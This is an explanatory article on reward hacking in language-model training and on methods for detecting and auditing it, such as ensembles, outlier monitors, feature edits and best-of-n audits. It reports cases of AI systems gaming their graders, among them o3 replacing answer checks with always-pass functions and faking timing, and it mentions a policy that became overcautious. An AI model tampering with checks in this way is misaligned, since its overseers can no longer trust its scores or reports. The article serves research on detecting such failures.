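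Su trained four language models with four mixtures of rewards each, for a total of 16 runs. One of the rewards was for answering questions from the HotpotQA dataset. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer, and the model earned 1 point if GPT-4o judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise. Su also tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

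Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Su trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, and the model's SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose sharply. Training on other questions could hardly have taught a small model so many new facts, so Su checked whether the answers were right.

The check searched the model's answers to a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training for the reference answer or its main words. The judge accepted 47 of these answers (31.3%). Su calls this the cleaner measurement but doesn't explain why it is so far below 95%. Only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference, slightly fewer than the 8.0% before training. The post's summary gives 6.7% as the share of accepted answers that contained the reference, but its table gives 15%, which means about 40 of the 47 accepted answers lacked it.

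Chance can't explain the result. Su ran the judge five times on the same answers, and it accepted between 32% and 34% each time.

### Was it the layout?

On HotpotQA, 59% of this run's answers contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a made-up section called "Key context", compared with at most 13%. Su tested whether layout alone raised the score by having GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content, then sending them back to the judge. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 doing the reformatting. The table shows how many answers the judge accepted.

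| Answers from | Test | Original | GPT-4o's layout | GPT-5's layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Run with mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Suspicious run | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Model before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Run with mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Suspicious run | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

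Reformatting raised the scores of ordinary answers by 7 to 17 points, so the judge favours structured text. Su argues that the suspicious run's score barely rose because the run had already gained all it could from this bias. This explanation fits three of the four comparisons, but the run gained 10 points on SimpleQA with GPT-4o's layout, almost as much as the others.

Layout is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because reformatting the untrained model's answers closed only 27 to 57% of the gap to the suspicious run's score. The invented "Key context" sections may account for some of the rest, since they can make a wrong answer look well supported and reformatting wouldn't add them. One weakness of the test is that a strong model may correct an answer while rewriting it, which might be why GPT-5's versions gained more. Removing the layout from the suspicious answers would have been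 a more direct test.

Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and hasn't seen the problem since. But the old prompt had produced it in only one run, so its absence from later runs is weak evidence that the new prompt is safe.

### Impossible speeds

Programs that grade code have produced similar cases. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write and improve kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outsiders could not verify the claimed speed-ups, and the company then admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in how the grader handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct results.

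Robert Tjarko Lange and colleagues at Sakana had published the kernels with their report, so anyone could inspect them. Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025) credits a Twitter user with finding the exploit this way. The same exploit occurs in other systems. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for such programs, lists several common tricks, including kernels that do nothing and pass because the grader reads a result already in memory. It also recommends checking whether a claimed speed is plausible, since a chip can do only so many calculations per second and a program that appears to exceed this limit must be skipping some of them.

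METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes more such tricks. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 and other models programming and research tasks with automatic grading. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer the grader had already calculated, returned it, and stopped the grader from measuring the true running time. In other runs, o3 replaced the answer check or the grading function with one that always reported success.

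METR found many of these cases by reading runs with unusually high scores. The graders in these cases are ordinary programs, and a model that takes control of one can give itself almost any score the program allows. Exploits of learned scorers may not produce scores that stand out so clearly.

### When nothing stands out

Reading only the high-scoring runs also missed many attempts to cheat. METR found exploits among these runs in three families of tasks, then read every run in those families and found many more, because many attempts had failed and so had not scored high. On another set of tasks, no score could exceed 1, so a successful cheat scored the same as a perfect solution. METR used a language model to look for cheating on those tasks instead.

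METR compared the two methods on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for high scores found three exploits and the language model found four. Two of these were the same, so five are known. If the methods miss exploits independently, the true total is about 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so both would have missed one. The numbers are too small for a reliable estimate, but METR also thinks it may have missed many cases.

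Even in Su's run, no single score was extreme, because every accepted answer earned 1 point whether it had the right fact or only a convincing layout. The problem was noticeable from the average score only because that average rose so far and so fast.

A bias that adds a little to many scores is harder to notice. ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins in its metaphors spread this way, and the 1-point bonus in the earlier example left no visible gap in the scores. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks only had to score higher than the average ordinary response, which suggests that many bad responses may never get close to the highest scores.

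Other checks also miss small exaggerations. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reran research agents' work on new data and compared the results with the original scores. The median difference was 0.08 for exploits that an audit had flagged and 0.01 for exploits that had passed the audit.

### High scores that were earned

A response can also get an extreme score because it is good. Coste and colleagues trained an ensemble (a group of five reward models trained on the same preferences with different random seeds) and combined the models' scores into one. They used the combined score to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses and measured true quality with a gold model.

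If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12,500 lies about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. When the researchers used the lowest of the five scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement, true quality did not decline over the whole range. When they used the plain average and a quarter of the training labels were wrong, true quality did decline. Each of these searches kept one response out of 12,500, so a developer couldn't have told from the rarity of the winning score which search had led to the decline.

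The gold model is only another reward model, but there is also some evidence from human preferences. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation experiment, the summaries people liked best had very high predicted rewards.

METR also reports a "very high false-positive rate" for both unusually high scores and its language-model monitor, so it uses them only to choose which runs people should read. Telling a clever solution from an exploit can require specialist knowledge and a careful reading of the code.

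### Would another reward model agree?

A second reward model can help show how much of a top score is deserved. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data.

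One reward model chose the best of n summaries of a Reddit post. The table shows the scores the chosen summary got from that model, from others with the same pretraining and from others with different pretraining. The figures are averages for the reward models with 3 billion parameters.

| n | Model that chose | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
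| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model is used to select the best of n summaries, its score for the selected summary at n = 2 is 0.64 higher than for a random one. Models with different pretraining score it 0.49 higher, which is 76% of that gain. The figure is also 76% at n = 64. About a quarter of the gain therefore comes from errors specific to one pretraining run, but this share doesn't grow as the scores become more extreme. If a new error specific to the selecting model had produced the highest scores, the percentage would have fallen as n increased.

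The models that share the chooser's pretraining confirm 89% of the gain at n = 64, so they are a less independent check. None of these comparisons can detect an error that all the models share.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

An ensemble can also penalise disagreement as it occurs. Coste and colleagues' second scoring rule is

score = average − λ × variance

where the variance measures how far the members' scores spread and λ, set to 0.5 in their main tests, controls the penalty. An invented example shows which errors the two conservative rules can catch:

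| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |

The average can't separate the first two responses, but the other rules clearly can. All three rules put the last response first.

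Taking the lowest of five reward models' scores makes sense only if the models share a zero point, which the usual training doesn't ensure. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

They found that reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, they drew five summaries per post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The similarity fell most with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. Disagreement within an ensemble can therefore give some warning that a policy is drifting into text on which the scores are unreliable.

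Some disagreement is normal, however. With 64 summaries to choose from, two of the 3-billion-parameter models with different pretraining picked the same one only 26% of the time. The models also gave high scores to each other's choices, so the disagreement doesn't mean that either choice was bad. A developer who treated every difference as a fault would reject many good summaries.

Ensembles also made it safer to train with a weaker KL penalty. In one experiment with assistant responses and reward models of 220 million parameters, Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.025. With a single reward model, the policy's score on a much larger reward model fell from 1.43 to −0.35. With the average of five differently pretrained models, it fell only from 1.51 to 1.22. Coste and colleagues found that their two conservative rules still needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation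 in reinforcement learning, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the result.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for bad habits that survived in policies trained on an ensemble, and they found five.

- **Lists.** About half of the assistant's answers became lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of responses were lists.
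- **Long summaries.** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- **Copying.** The longest passage that these summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- **Short summaries.** When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter.
- **Missing numbers.** The same news summaries included fewer figures.

Most of these outputs would look normal to someone who read only one. The two habits in the news summaries make sense as ways to avoid errors, as do the two-token summaries described earlier. The lists are harder to explain because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so someone counting lists in the training data would not have predicted the problem.

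All the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so no penalty for disagreement could have stopped the policy from producing them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it for text far from their training data. If all the models extrapolate the same pattern in the same direction, the ensemble can show little uncertainty even when all its scores are wrong.

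The larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, also missed some of the decline. Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data and judged the outputs from written instructions, identified more cases in which further training made the policy worse.

### Outliers inside a reward model

Another method examines the numbers a reward model computes before it produces a score, instead of the score itself. In an ordinary reward model, these numbers describe many features of a response, including some unrelated to quality. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead uses InfoRM, a reward model that describes each response with only 128 or 256 numbers. Its training rewards descriptions that predict people's preferences and penalises any further information about the response.

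The researchers first run ordinary responses, written before reinforcement learning, through InfoRM and record the average μ of their descriptions and the covariance matrix Σ, which measures how the numbers vary together. For a new response with description s, they compute the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This distance gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where ordinary responses hardly vary. If one number usually varies by 0.1 and another independently varies by 2, a deviation of 0.5 counts as 5 for the first number and 0.25 for the second.

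If the descriptions of ordinary responses follow a normal distribution, D² follows a known distribution, which the researchers use to set a cutoff that only 1% of ordinary responses would exceed. When each description has 128 numbers, an ordinary response typically has a distance of about 11.3, and the cutoff is about 13.0. The researchers flag responses beyond the cutoff and use the share flagged as a warning signal during training.

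In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, bad responses from trained policies consistently lay much further out than normal ones. The share of flagged responses was low early in training and then rose sharply. *InfoRM* (2024) described an earlier version of the method, which used a different measure of distance and showed a sudden jump between steps 600 and 700 of one run. Developers can stop training when they see such a jump. Miao and colleagues found that, with an ordinary reward model, this worked better than a KL penalty.

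These results are promising, but they cover only certain faults. GPT-4 decided which responses were bad, and its instructions listed severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question, which are all fairly obvious problems. The tests don't show whether a response with somewhat too many lists, or one with a false fact in a tidy layout, would also be an outlier.

The true false-alarm rate is also probably higher than 1%. Before computing the average and covariance, the researchers remove the ordinary responses that lie furthest out, to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution. Responses like the removed ones will still occur in practice, and the method may well flag them.

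Outliers were not a reliable sign of bad responses in an ordinary reward model, and neither of two simpler distance measures worked well even in InfoRM. A developer can train a policy on an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only to monitor it, but must train InfoRM first. The method's warning also comes with some delay, according to the 2024 paper.

### How much an extreme score is worth

The three warning signs differ in which faults they catch and in how often they raise false alarms:

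| Warning sign | Faults found | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually high score | Three of five known exploits in METR's comparison | Failed exploits, small biases, cheats where scores have a maximum | Very common, according to METR |
| Disagreement between reward models | Errors peculiar to one model | Lists, length, copying and other shared errors | Good answers that the models rank differently |
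| Outliers in InfoRM | Repetition, excessive caution, irrelevance | Unknown for other faults | Designed to be 1%, probably higher |

The value of any such sign also depends on how common exploits are. METR found them in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where o3 could read the entire scoring function. Suppose a check catches 60% of exploits, as the search for high scores did in METR's small comparison, and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs (a figure invented for this example). If 1% of 1,000 runs contain an exploit, the check flags about 6 runs with exploits and 50 honest runs, so about 11% of its warnings are correct. If 30% contain one, it flags 180 runs with exploits and 35 honest runs, so about 84% of its warnings are correct.

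Exploits may also become more common as training methods change. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited flawed task instructions. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of exploits by 32% to 170%.

An extreme score is strong evidence that the reason for the score has changed when something outside the scorer limits what an honest output could achieve. For example, a chip has a maximum speed, and a small model can't know thousands of facts it never learned. Reward-model scores usually have no such limit. An extreme one may only mean that someone searched through many responses, and the highest-scoring of 12,500 responses can be excellent or worse than the highest-scoring of 100. An extreme score is a good reason to read the output, but a policy with only ordinary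 scores may still be earning them with longer answers, more lists or occasional mentions of goblins.

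## How can the highest-scoring outputs be audited?

If the highest-scoring outputs show that a reward model overrates long answers, one repair is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this repair in *Reward Bias Substitution* and found that it made answers shorter but less accurate. An audit therefore has to check for other faults as well as whether the known one has disappeared.

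### A length penalty with side effects

The researchers trained a small chat model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against the Skywork reward model that gave gibberish higher scores than GPT-5's answers. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies at each setting. They then gave each policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 trivia questions, and asked it to state how likely each of its trivia answers was to be correct.

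| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Before this training, the model's trivia accuracy was 56% and its average confidence was 81%, almost the same as with λ = 0. The decline therefore came from the penalty and not from reinforcement learning in general. With the strongest penalty, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

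Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that once training can no longer raise the score through length, it does so through a related feature, in this case confidence. This is plausible because a length penalty discourages the extra words people use to hedge, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. But the researchers didn't check whether confident wording earned the trained policies higher scores. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the gap between them grew mostly because of wrong answers, which the explanation covers less well. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52% and the experiment covers one policy and one reward model.

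### What a fixed test set can't show

Benchmarks such as RewardBench score a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no result computed from such a set can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far. This holds even if the true quality of every response is known.

The proof uses an example with three features, say length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The reward model adds up all three, although only quality should count, and the developers then remove the length term. The three features are unrelated in the test set, so this correction raises the correlation between score and quality from 0.58 to 0.71, which looks like a clear improvement.

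Training, however, changes the policy's own outputs, in which the features may be correlated. With a KL penalty of weight β, removing the length term changes the average of each other feature by

change = −(correlation with length) / β

If a policy's longer outputs tend to be better, removing the reward for length also lowers quality somewhat. The table shows the results for four policies when β = 1.

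| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias moved to confidence |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four policies use the same corrected reward model, with the same test results. (The example in the paper has a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls. Its definition of substitution counts a change in either direction, and the proof works equally well with the negative correlation used here.)

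The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. In practice, benchmark results are somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who optimised policies against ten reward models and measured the results with other reward models. RewardBench accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n and at 0.61 with the outcome of reinforcement learning.

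An auditor can optimise once against the original score and once against the corrected one, then compare the two sets of outputs. If the comparison covers true quality and every other feature that shouldn't affect the score, it distinguishes the four outcomes, because they are defined by exactly these measurements. Best-of-n is enough for a first comparison.

Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-64 in this way to retest two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. One correction, by Huang and colleagues, subtracts the score predicted from length alone. Across all prompts together, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On one reward model the correlation went from +0.07 to −0.14, so the correction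 replaced a bias towards long answers with a stronger bias towards short ones. The corrected model's top-scoring responses won 48.2% of comparisons with the original model's. On another model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The other correction removes a direction in the reward model's internal state that separates long from short answers to the same prompt. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero on all five models for general questions. Its choices won more than half of the comparisons on four of those models and 46.2% on the fifth. Fein and Lamparth had helped develop this method, so an independent test would be useful.

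The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough about the optimised outputs to show that the correction had removed a bias without another replacing it.

### A procedure in five steps

These results and the earlier ones suggest a procedure for auditing the outputs that any scorer rates highest. The table lists the steps in order, with the evidence for each.

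| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Search for high scores with several methods, from weak to strong | Tested. Strong searches found gibberish that random sampling had missed. |
| Read the top outputs beside ordinary ones for the same prompt | Partly tested. METR found exploits by reading high-scoring runs, but the benefit of the side-by-side comparison is an inference. |
| Edit one feature at a time and rescore | Tested on reward models and judges. |
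| Check true quality with people or reference answers | Tested. This check revealed most of the failures in earlier sections. |
| Measure length, confidence and flattery together | Tested in one training experiment, by Lamparth and colleagues. |

The order is also an inference, based mainly on cost. Reading the outputs suggests which features to edit, and editing them shows which ones are worth the expense of human ratings.

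### Searching at rising strength

An auditor can start with best-of-n sampling from the policy the developer plans to use, at n = 10, 100 and 1,000. The auditor can then try reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, and finally a gradient-guided search or a search that starts from scrambled text. Recording both the score and the true quality of the outputs at each level shows where higher scores stop reflecting higher quality.

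The results also help developers set priorities. If a product only picks the best of 16 responses, a failure that appears at n = 10 is urgent, while gibberish that takes thousands of training steps to find can wait. A developer planning a long training run needs to know about both. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with at least two policies from different model families, because in their theorem the outcome depends only on the policy.

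### How many outputs to read

Suppose an auditor takes the best of 100 responses to each of 300 randomly chosen prompts, reads the 300 winners and finds no failures. If winners fail with probability p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^300

If 0.99% of the highest-scoring outputs fail, a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no failures. An auditor who finds no failures in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the highest-scoring outputs fail. One failure in the sample would raise that limit to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%.

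The limit applies only to similar prompts, the same policy and the same search. It also holds only if the reader notices every failure. If the reader notices only half of them, the upper limit on the true rate after finding none in 300 outputs is about 2%. Readers are more likely to miss a wrong date in a well-organised answer than gibberish.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses, an auditor must read about 30,000 random responses, since 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. If responses with that failure outscore all others, the auditor can instead generate 1,000 responses to each of 30 prompts and read only the highest-scoring response to each. The chance of seeing the failure is still 95%, and the computer still generates 30,000 responses, but the auditor reads only 30 of them.

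This shortcut doesn't work for failures with only moderately high scores, so auditors should also read a random sample of outputs from the rest of the score range. Finding strings that the policy would almost never write still requires a stronger search.

### Reading top and ordinary outputs together

Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids the problem that raw scores for different prompts have different zero points. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example from 1,000 answers to a school mathematics problem about laundry. The reward model's top-ranked answer sets out its reasoning in four numbered steps but confuses two of the people in the problem, so it arrives at 50 pounds instead of the correct 100. For another problem, about hamsters and guinea pigs, the same reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000.

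The wrong answer scored 0.15 and the correct one 0.31, so a list of raw scores for both problems would have placed the wrong answer lower, where it might have been missed. Its rank among the answers to its own prompt shows the error immediately.

Auditors can compare how often words and types of formatting appear in a few hundred top-scoring outputs and in the same number of ordinary ones. This can reveal habits that no single pair of outputs would show, such as frequent mentions of goblins.

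### Editing one feature at a time

An auditor who reads the outputs and suspects that a feature raises the score can test this by editing only that feature, as Su did with the layout of existing answers. Language models can now propose the features and write the edits. Lamparth and colleagues report that a team led by Wang tested 17 such features on the Skywork reward model from the length-penalty experiment, using rewrites that kept the length constant. Ten features raised the score even though a language-model judge preferred the text without them. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

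*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation names one behaviour, such as answering the question before giving background. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model rescores both. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring response's score rises and the higher-scoring response's score falls. The researchers then trained the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

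On three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's explanations passed, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's without this training. If an edit has no real effect, both scores will still move in the predicted direction about a quarter of the time by chance, so even the best of these explanations needs testing before anyone relies on it.

In one edit, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a poor answer to "Why can cattle fly?" raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, although the answer still suggested that cattle have wings. Another prompt asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. A worked solution that ended in 24 scored 4.81, and a bare answer of 4 scored 2.39. Removing the steps from the worked solution lowered its score by 3.59 points, which put it below the bare answer. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by only 1.31 points, so the size of an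 effect depends on which response the auditor edits.

An edit can also change more than the auditor intended. He et al. asked two language models to rate how well the edits left everything else unchanged. The average ratings were above 9 out of 10, but one of the models had also written the edits.

For one 7-billion-parameter reward model, the explainer found six habits that add little substance:

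- padding
- formal wording
- repeating the user's own details
- mentioning neighbouring topics
- assertive phrasing
- precise-looking figures for uncertainty

Retraining on examples of such habits raised this model's accuracy on a benchmark of known exploits from 70.2% to 78.7%, while retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. On all three reward models, the targeted examples accounted for only about 30 to 40% of the improvement.

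### Finding biases in judges

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for biases in language-model judges. A stronger language model, the teacher, rewrites the worse of two answers to appeal to a known bias. If the judge then picks the worse answer, it has to explain its choice and elaborate on the explanation. The teacher reads these explanations and names any new biases they suggest. To test each new bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, to appeal to that bias. The bias is confirmed if the judge's error rate goes up.

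The method confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges with up to 14 billion parameters. These include preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match a source word for word. On average, the error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Some of the biases may be noise, because any increase in the error rate counted as confirmation.

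Length may also explain much of the effect. In the RewardBench test with Llama, the teacher's edits lengthened the wrong answers from an average of 183 tokens to 241, and the error rate rose from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the edited answers back to roughly their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. With a Mistral model, the rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7% and fell back to 36.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause, because the rates stayed slightly above the original ones. But about nine tenths of the increase disappeared. Cutting the answers may also have removed the biased passages, so the test doesn't show whether length is the main cause.

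A second result is less open to this objection. JudgeBench-Pro is a harder test built using ten of the biases, and its wrong answers are only 8.4% longer than before. Four of five strong judges did no better than guessing on it, and GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time. The ten biases came from a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters, so an auditor can look for weaknesses in a small model, with less computation, and then try them on a large one. The error rates don't show how often judges fail in ordinary use, because the test includes only pairs that another judge, Qwen3-32B, got wrong whichever answer came first.

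### Looking inside a reward model

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a model's internal state into a few active features, out of many thousands, that people can often interpret. In the blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs applied autoencoders trained by Jannik Brinkmann to a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The autoencoders had 32,000 features for each of six layers. Riggs used an approximation that takes little compute to pick the 300 features with the largest apparent effect on the score, then removed them one at a time and measured how the score changed.

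Some of the important features were very superficial. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did having the assistant say that it was wrong and the user was right. Web addresses and the phrase "I don't know" lowered the score. The effect of web addresses probably came from the training data, where a reader of the post found 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contained one and 199 in which only the preferred response did.

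Removing the features usually accounted for only part of a score difference. After Riggs removed three features related to admitting a mistake, the score fell but stayed above that of the original answer. The study covered the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences out of about 155,000, and the edited examples were all shorter than 100 tokens. The autoencoders for later layers were harder to interpret. The reward model is old and fairly inaccurate, and Riggs would be surprised to find the same faults in ChatGPT's reward model.

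Another reader asked whether the method was better than looking at high-scoring answers, guessing what they had in common and editing the text to check. Riggs didn't compare the two, but suggested that the features can reveal accidental changes. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias might also remove the final full stop. The autoencoder could show that the score depends on the full stop. For most auditors, reading and editing is the easier way to start.

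### Checking quality and other features

The judge of true quality should be as independent of the reward model as possible. A judge trained on similar preferences may share the reward model's errors, as members of an ensemble often do. Reference answers are best where they exist. Otherwise, people need to read a sample of the outputs, with enough time to check facts.

Length, confidence and flattery are best measured together because they tend to change together. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts by people who, according to other users, had behaved badly. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty for length could favour flattery. It apparently didn't in the length-penalty experiment, where the share of correct answers that the policies abandoned when a user questioned them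 did not change significantly. However, that share was already 65% before training, which left little room for an increase.

No set of measurements is complete. After applying a different length penalty, Miao and colleagues found that a policy had become too cautious and refused reasonable requests. None of these three measures would detect that problem directly. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise claiming only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

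If true quality has fallen after a correction, they suggest repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction. An improvement at half strength would mean the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried useful information that the correction removed. They have not yet tried this on the corrections they retested.

### Building caution into the selection

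Best-of-n can also include a warning signal in the selection itself. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal state for ordinary responses. Its predictions should be worse for unusual responses, so they subtract the prediction error from the score:

cautious score = r − λ · (prediction error)²

Here, r is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The tests used the OpenAssistant reward model and responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The predictor was trained only on answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the tests also covered harder mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

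| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical response worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's scores, so those scores were evidently making the selection worse.

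Larger versions of the network predicted the reward model's internal state more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, probably because they also predicted it well for unusual responses. The choice of target mattered much more. When the network learned to predict a random network's output instead, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 75%.

The penalty moved the wrong answer about laundry from 1st to 996th place and the correct answer about hamsters from 976th to 1st. Only the correct answer had the required marker before its final number, so part of the benefit may come from detecting the expected format. Yu and colleagues tested only tasks with a single correct answer. For a story or a joke, the same method would penalise originality, and it would not correct a bad habit that is already common in ordinary responses.
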